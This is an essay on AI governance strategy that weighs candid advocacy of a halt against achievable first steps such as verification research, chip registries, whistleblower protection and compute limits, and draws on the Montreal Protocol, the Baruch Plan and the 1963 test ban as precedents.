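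The same seems true of an AI adviser who recommends audits while believing that only a halt would be enough. She doesn't have to give her estimate of the chance of extinction at every meeting. But if the minister is likely to conclude that audits are sufficient, and would decide differently if he knew what she thought, she is withholding the information he most needs. A lobbyist who everyone knows is promoting one bill has more freedom to discuss only that bill, but still shouldn't answer falsely when asked about other matters.

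The adviser may have respectable reasons for silence. She might be an expert on auditing who distrusts her own opinions about superintelligence. She might also fear that the minister will stop listening and choose a worse adviser, and that even the audit law will fail. The first reason is good if she really is unsure, and she can say so. The second is harder to accept. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed asking whether we could defend a deception openly to reasonable people, including those it affects. "We let you think this was enough because you would have stopped listening" fails that test.

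Advisers who keep quiet about the policy they think is necessary also do harm that no single adviser sees. Suppose a minister consults ten experts, six of whom believe a halt is necessary. If five of the six recommend only audits, he hears one call for a halt and takes it for an eccentric opinion, although most of his advisers share it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of concealment preference falsification. Each expert who conceals the opinion makes anyone who voices it look stranger, which gives the others more reason to keep quiet.

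MIRI claims that something like this has happened in AI policy. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but some people have begun to say the same things publicly. According to Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, posted that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. A commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that someone who wants radical change but advocates only centrist reforms misleads people about what she believes. Demanding a halt as a bargaining position while privately hoping for audits would be equally misleading.

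### Dividing the work

Because one group can't easily both state the ideal policy and negotiate, different groups could take on each role. MIRI describes its own role partly this way, saying that the field already has plenty of negotiators but too few groups that speak candidly. Each group can build the skills and reputation that suit its role, and an official who finds MIRI too extreme can still work with another group. For this to work, officials only need to hear both what would be enough and what they can do this year, so it doesn't depend on the contrast effects that the experiments failed to establish for groups like these.

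Having some groups ask for the whole policy and others for a part works badly when they attack each other, because an official who wants to do nothing can quote each side against the other. In September 2026, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. This is hard to reconcile with his own strategy. ControlAI plans to inform legislators, build a coalition of countries and then negotiate a ban, and a slowdown would give it more time to do so. Amodei's statement that a pause is infeasible, meanwhile, gives officials a reason not to look into one. When he outlined possible legislation in November, Casar replied "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" and called for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

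Advocates do less damage by withholding support from a measure than by attacking it. ControlAI doesn't support moratoriums on data centres because it thinks they fail to address extinction. Not supporting them keeps its message clear and leaves others free to campaign for them.

The split among advocates does the most harm when it reaches a vote. In December 2009 the Australian Senate rejected a carbon trading scheme by 41 votes to 33. The five Green senators voted against it because they thought its targets were far too weak. With their votes, it would have passed. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 under a law the Greens helped to design, then repealed it in 2014. The Greens' defenders say the later law was better, while their critics say the earlier scheme would have had time to become established. No one can know whether it would have lasted, but a similar vote on AI could happen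 if supporters of a ban come to hold the balance of power in a legislature.

Both kinds of group could usually agree to say that a bill is worth passing but not enough. They can't honestly say this if one of them thinks the bill would do harm, as MIRI presumably would if a bill only required companies to publish their research.

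## First steps that make the full policy more likely

The main proposal for reconciling ideal governance with actor-focused policy is to support achievable measures that make stronger policy easier to adopt later. A campaigner for an international halt and a legislator with one bill to pass this year could both support such a measure. To follow this proposal, people need a way to tell which achievable measures lead towards the ideal, even though they disagree about what the ideal is.

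### Directions instead of a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, handle the disagreement by recommending directions of change rather than an end state. They ask how anyone's current views on policy should shift if superintelligence is coming. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a set of values or a policy position, and the arrow shows which way someone who starts there should move.

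Let *X* be the weight that someone thinks governments should give economic equality today, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The approach looks for a function *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) that gives the weight the same person should favour in those circumstances. If a socialist starts at 7 out of 10, a libertarian starts at 1, and the function adds 2 to each, they still disagree about how much equality matters, but they agree that superintelligence is a reason to give it more weight. The approach works only if there are patterns like this. If superintelligence affected each ideology differently, with no common pattern, the function would just be a lookup table with a separate entry for each ideology.

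One of their arguments is that economic growth would make generosity easier. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of its output could give everyone alive in 2018 a basic income of $40,000 a year. Voters who now oppose redistribution because of its cost would then have a far weaker reason to oppose it. For an extremely rich state, the difference between giving 0% and 0.1% would matter more than the difference between 1% and 10%.

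Bostrom and colleagues leave out shifts that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries more reason to attack the other, but neither would welcome more attacks as a general rule. The same reasoning rules out recommending that countries race harder, even if every country had a selfish reason to do it.

They arrive at twelve desirable features of policy, in four groups:

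| Group | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Quick progress to safe superintelligence and its benefits; AI safety; drastic controls if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little chaos |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; enough generosity to satisfy values that cost little; continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
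| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt |

Several of these conflict. Drastic controls might mean a single world authority, intensive surveillance or the suppression of research, and any of these would upset the existing distribution of power. Dafoe describes this in his agenda as a tension between security and autonomy, and much of the argument over Plan A is about it. Quick progress also competes with safety, and people's interests differ. A woman of 80 who hopes AI will extend her life has more reason than her granddaughter to accept a faster, riskier path. A lasting promise to share the benefits needs rules that future governments can't easily change, which makes policy harder to adapt.

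The ability to slow AI down would partly resolve the conflict between decisive government and ordinary politics because, as Bostrom and his co-authors say, the world would not need to make such rapid decisions. But slowing down also delays the benefits, which makes another conflict worse.

The approach is fairly neutral between values, but it depends on a particular forecast. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology doesn't expect the special circumstances, so she has no reason to follow the arrows. The arrows also describe movement on all twelve features at once, and the theory of second best implies that following only some of them could leave people worse off. For example, a government might acquire the power to impose drastic controls without doing anything to limit how that power is used.

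### The problem of sequencing

Dafoe hopes that a good enough ideal would make its own adoption more likely. If someone designed a model of AI governance that was appealing, realistic and stable once in place, rivals would have a shared goal and a reason to stop racing. "The problem then reduces to one of sequencing," he writes. This may be too hopeful, because each step needs the agreement of everyone who could block it at that point.

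He does give a good reason to start early. Nobody yet knows which country or company will own most of the wealth from advanced AI, so promising now to share it costs each of them little in expectation. Once one of them owns that wealth, the same promise will cost it far more.

In Dafoe's account, international cooperation often begins with informal norms, proceeds to weak treaties between a few countries and then consolidates in institutions. He distinguishes four models of international body, each more powerful than the last:

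| Model | What the body does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means | Part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) work |
| Verification | Also checks compliance, and authorises states to impose sanctions | The IAEA and the World Trade Organization |
| Enforcement | Has enough power to enforce the rules itself | None named |
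| Control | Holds the dangerous technology itself, outside the great powers' control | The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 |

The IAEA's history suggests how far a body can move through these models. It began in 1957 with limited inspection powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, made IAEA inspections compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency drew up a stronger inspection agreement, which many states have accepted. So the agency became much better at finding out what countries were doing, but it still can't force them to stop.

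Plan A might not need more than that. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the plan has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what it was doing.

### Four tests for a first step

Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, recommends looking for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many views of the risk, and then choosing the most neglected. This is a sensible way to avoid zero-sum fights. But some measures are acceptable to everyone because they lead nowhere, so a first step should pass four tests:

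1. It helps even if nothing follows.
2. It builds a capacity that the full policy needs.
3. It creates supporters for the next step.
4. People with rival views of the risk can accept it.

Passing the first test protects against second-best problems. The second and third tests check whether the measure makes the full policy more likely. The fourth affects whether a measure can be enacted and whether it survives a change of government. For example, President Biden ordered companies in 2023 to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

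The value of a step, measured as a reduction in risk, is

*b* + Δ*p* × *V*,

where *b* is the reduction it achieves directly, Δ*p* is the change it makes to the probability of the full policy, and *V* is how much safer the full policy is than the alternative. If the alternative is a race, *V* is 47 percentage points on Lifland's estimates (75% minus 28%). A measure that did nothing directly but made Plan A 2 points more likely would lower the risk by about 0.9 points.

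Five measures often appear on lists of first steps. These ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Helps alone | Builds capacity | Creates supporters | Acceptable to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | A little | Strongly | Somewhat | Mostly |
| Chip tracking | Yes | Strongly | Yes, but often for containing China | Disputed |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
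| Government technical capacity | Probably | Strongly | Yes | Mostly |
| Limit on computing power for research | Yes, unless rivals gain too much | Yes | Uncertain | Often not |

#### Verification research

In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A doesn't strictly require any new technology. Inspectors could go into every data centre today and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold, and therefore off. This would be ruinously expensive, because the chips could not serve customers. He estimates that a crash programme to set up new, transparent data centres would take 6 to 18 months.

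An inference-only retrofit is equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, expects AI companies to be very powerful by the time anyone needs to verify a deal, and to lobby hard against shutting down their main source of revenue. The retrofit would avoid most of that loss and so give them less reason to object, which may be as useful as creating a supporter. Marsh wants the government to fund working versions, try them in small data centres, and then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion. He thinks the conversions would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

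This work is at an early stage. *Plan A*, a July 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, includes parts of the retrofit in its list of open problems and says they are in progress but need more work. Kokotajlo also wants a device that would let foreign auditors bring their own AI into a data centre. The AI would examine everything there and report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and the auditors would then destroy the device. He says this technology doesn't really exist yet. It would be especially valuable under an agreement that kept research secret, so even people who reject Plan A's demand for openness have a reason to develop it.

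Verification research does little good if no agreement follows, though some of it would make models harder to steal either way. The main reason to start it early is that it takes a long time and doesn't commit anyone to a treaty.

#### Chip tracking

Marsh proposes a registry of AI chips above a certain performance, recording where each one is and who owns it. Intelligence agencies could start cataloguing foreign data centres without a treaty. He thinks the US president could probably demand the information about domestic chips under the Defense Production Act. The United States and China could later check their registries against each other. Delay makes the registry harder to build, because the world keeps adding chips and China is learning to make more of its own.

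A registry creates supporters, but many of them want it to keep chips from China rather than to make a deal. Kokotajlo advises either enforcing the export controls or repealing them. Marsh is unsure whether the controls help. Weakening their position might make China's leaders more willing to negotiate, or it might make the United States less interested in a deal.

Critics worry that tracking would spread to ordinary computers, and Plan A does allow for controls on consumer hardware. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of this hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. A law could partly address this worry by setting a high performance threshold and requiring a new vote to lower it.

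#### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection is the easiest of the five measures to defend to people who disagree about AI, since it is useful whether the danger is superintelligence or a faulty medical product. Kokotajlo, Todd and *Radical Optionality*, a set of recommendations for governments, all support it. It is also partly in place. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* asks Congress to pass a national law.

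Insiders could also help to verify an agreement, as they would for the research ban in MIRI's treaty. But an American law would not protect an engineer in China, so verification by insiders would be one-sided unless other countries passed similar laws.

#### Government technical capacity

Marsh argues that political will is low mainly because few policymakers understand that AI with general human-level ability might arrive within a few years. He proposes a two-year investigation by a joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. If he is right, helping officials understand the problem will directly create support, because those who understand it will ask for the powers to deal with it.

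The proposed funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, is small. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million, and that safety advocates disagreed about whether the bill did enough. The political groups Leading the Future and Public First together spent more than either amount on November's elections.

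The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. The framework leaves CAISI to develop these methods later with the companies it would evaluate. Working with them may be unavoidable while they employ most of the experts, but it gives them influence over the tests they will have to pass.

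More capable officials could also do harm by writing bad regulations or helping a president take control of the industry. Marsh considers this a minor risk. Someone as worried about concentration of power as Kokotajlo is might want Congress to gain the expertise before the White House does.

#### A limit on computing power for research

Kokotajlo's most ambitious early measure would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research. In his example, companies would have to use at least 80% to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and development. He told 80,000 Hours that this was more feasible than people in Washington would expect, and that some researchers at the companies were interested.

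The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research computing power tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Suppose a company now spends 60% of its computing power on research, so that the limit cuts this to a third. If the slowdown follows a power law, a cut by a factor of *k* slows progress by

*k*^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ *k*^0.78.

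For a threefold cut, this is about 2.4, and the interval becomes 1.8 to 2.7. A dangerous transition that would have lasted 6 months would then last about 14 months.

However, the limit applies to a share of a company's computing power, and the total keeps growing. If the total doubles each year, then after about 19 months 20% of it equals 60% of the original total, and the company has as much computing power for research as before the limit. Research would still go more slowly than it would have without the limit. The rule would also reward companies for building more data centres. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as research, for instance when a company uses its customers' conversations to train the next model.

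These decisions would be good practice for inspectors, who would need to tell research from ordinary service under Plan A. The limit might also please customers, who would get more of the available capacity. But the limit would slow American developers whether or not China followed, so it comes much closer than the other four to a unilateral pause.

### Three nuclear and environmental precedents

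No AI treaty is old enough to show whether first steps lead anywhere, but older agreements give some idea.

#### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Industrialised countries would first freeze their use of CFCs, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. These cuts were smaller than the 95% American negotiators had sought, but in 1990 the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

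The protocol's text made it easier to go further. It required the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years in light of new science. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption could deepen the cuts for every member, without each parliament ratifying the change. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them.

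Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit, because once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. Industry also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the substitutes. It endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

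#### The Baruch Plan

The American government began by proposing something close to the full policy on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from mining onward. The authority could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

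Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic bombs, but they disagreed about which step should come first, because whoever moved first would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan could not go ahead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

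We don't know that a smaller request than Baruch's would have succeeded. Stalin already had a bomb project, and he might have refused any arrangement that let foreign inspectors into the country.

#### The 1963 test ban

In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how many inspections a year would be enough to catch underground tests. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would allow three at most. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

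In the preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time". But the treaty set no timetable, and the American military had supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 tests after 1963. The public had complained mainly about radioactive fallout, and pressure on governments eased once fallout declined.

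A comprehensive ban on nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996. It has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, any of which can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Better verification was not enough to secure the missing ratifications, even though the treaty's monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

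#### What made the difference

| | Montreal Protocol | Baruch Plan | 1963 test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Halve the use of CFCs | International control of atomic energy | Stop all tests except underground ones |
| Means of going further | Regular reviews and binding votes | Not needed | A promise to keep negotiating |
| Powerful groups that gained from going further | Makers of substitutes | Few in Moscow, as its leaders saw it | Few, since weapons laboratories wanted to test |
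| Harm the public could see afterwards | Continued | Not applicable | Mostly ended |
| Outcome | Phase-out agreed within three years | Rejected | Full ban not in force 63 years later |

Two of the three cases began with partial measures, but only one of those, the Montreal Protocol, soon led to the full policy. The size of the first request therefore doesn't explain the outcomes. The protocol included a procedure for going further, and powerful companies could profit from its use. Three cases that differ in so many ways can't show which factor mattered most. CFCs, for example, were far less important to national security than nuclear weapons.

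A few countries control the supply of the most advanced chips, so members of an AI agreement could deny those chips to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals. This advantage will shrink as China's own chip industry improves.

An AI equivalent of DuPont is harder to find. Companies that make monitoring equipment would gain from a stricter agreement, but they are small. The leading developers would be limiting their main product. Plan A would at least leave them supervised AI to sell, while a halt would leave them only the models they have. Scientists could also measure ozone with instruments everyone accepted, whereas a four-yearly review of an AI treaty would begin with an argument about how to measure the danger.

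AI is closer to nuclear weapons in military value, and the test ban suggests one way an early AI law could fail. If the law covered only released models, a company could still use a more dangerous model internally to automate its own research. The public would see fewer accidents, but the work that most worries Kokotajlo would continue out of public view.

The Baruch Plan's dispute over who must act first would also return. China might ask the United States to lift its chip restrictions before opening its data centres, and the United States might insist on the reverse. Marsh suggests avoiding much of this dispute with a first deal in which the two countries would inspect each other's large data centres without yet limiting what either may build. China might still refuse, as the Soviet Union did, because inspection itself reveals a great deal.

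### When a first step becomes the last

The obvious objection to small steps is that they may use up the time, attention and goodwill that the full policy needs. Time is the most serious concern. Even the successful Montreal Protocol took more than eight years to get from signing to the phase-out in industrialised countries. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated in about two years. On that timeline, a legislature that adopts one measure, studies the results and then considers the next would be far too slow.

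This is more a reason to take the steps at the same time than to reject them. Engineers can build retrofits while officials compile a registry and Congress funds CAISI. Todd argues for working out the details of a slowdown now so that they are ready when political will arrives. He thinks even one extra year could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development. If a crisis made a slowdown politically possible in 2028, governments could use a retrofit that already worked but not one that still needed 18 months of development.

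The test ban supports the worry that a first step could reduce public attention. A law that stopped AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers might satisfy much of the public, as the end of fallout did. Suppose the law directly lowered the risk of takeover by half a percentage point, but the resulting complacency made Plan A just one point less likely. Using Lifland's figures in the formula, the second effect would raise the risk by 0.47 points, cancelling nearly all the benefit.

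Refusing small steps doesn't preserve the chance for the full policy either. After the Baruch Plan failed, the world had no international control of atomic energy, and it didn't get even a modest inspection agency until 1957, when three countries already had the bomb. People who hold out for a halt on AI can't assume the public will stay alarmed until a government is ready to offer one.

A weak regime is most likely to become permanent when it displaces stronger rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the proposed federal framework carries this risk. Congress can override state laws in a day, but building federal evaluations will take years. If Congress overrode the state laws first, companies would for a time face neither working state laws nor a working federal regime, and they would have a strong reason to prolong that period. Congress could avoid this by leaving each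 state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it is operating.

Legislators could also follow the Montreal Protocol by requiring regular reviews and letting a regulator tighten thresholds without a new statute. Such provisions are hard to win. California's SB 1047 included a clause giving a regulator this power over thresholds, but SB 53 dropped it. Developers that accept a law because it is mild will probably resist a clause that allows it to become strict. For someone who wants the full policy, that clause may be more valuable than another duty in the first version of the law.
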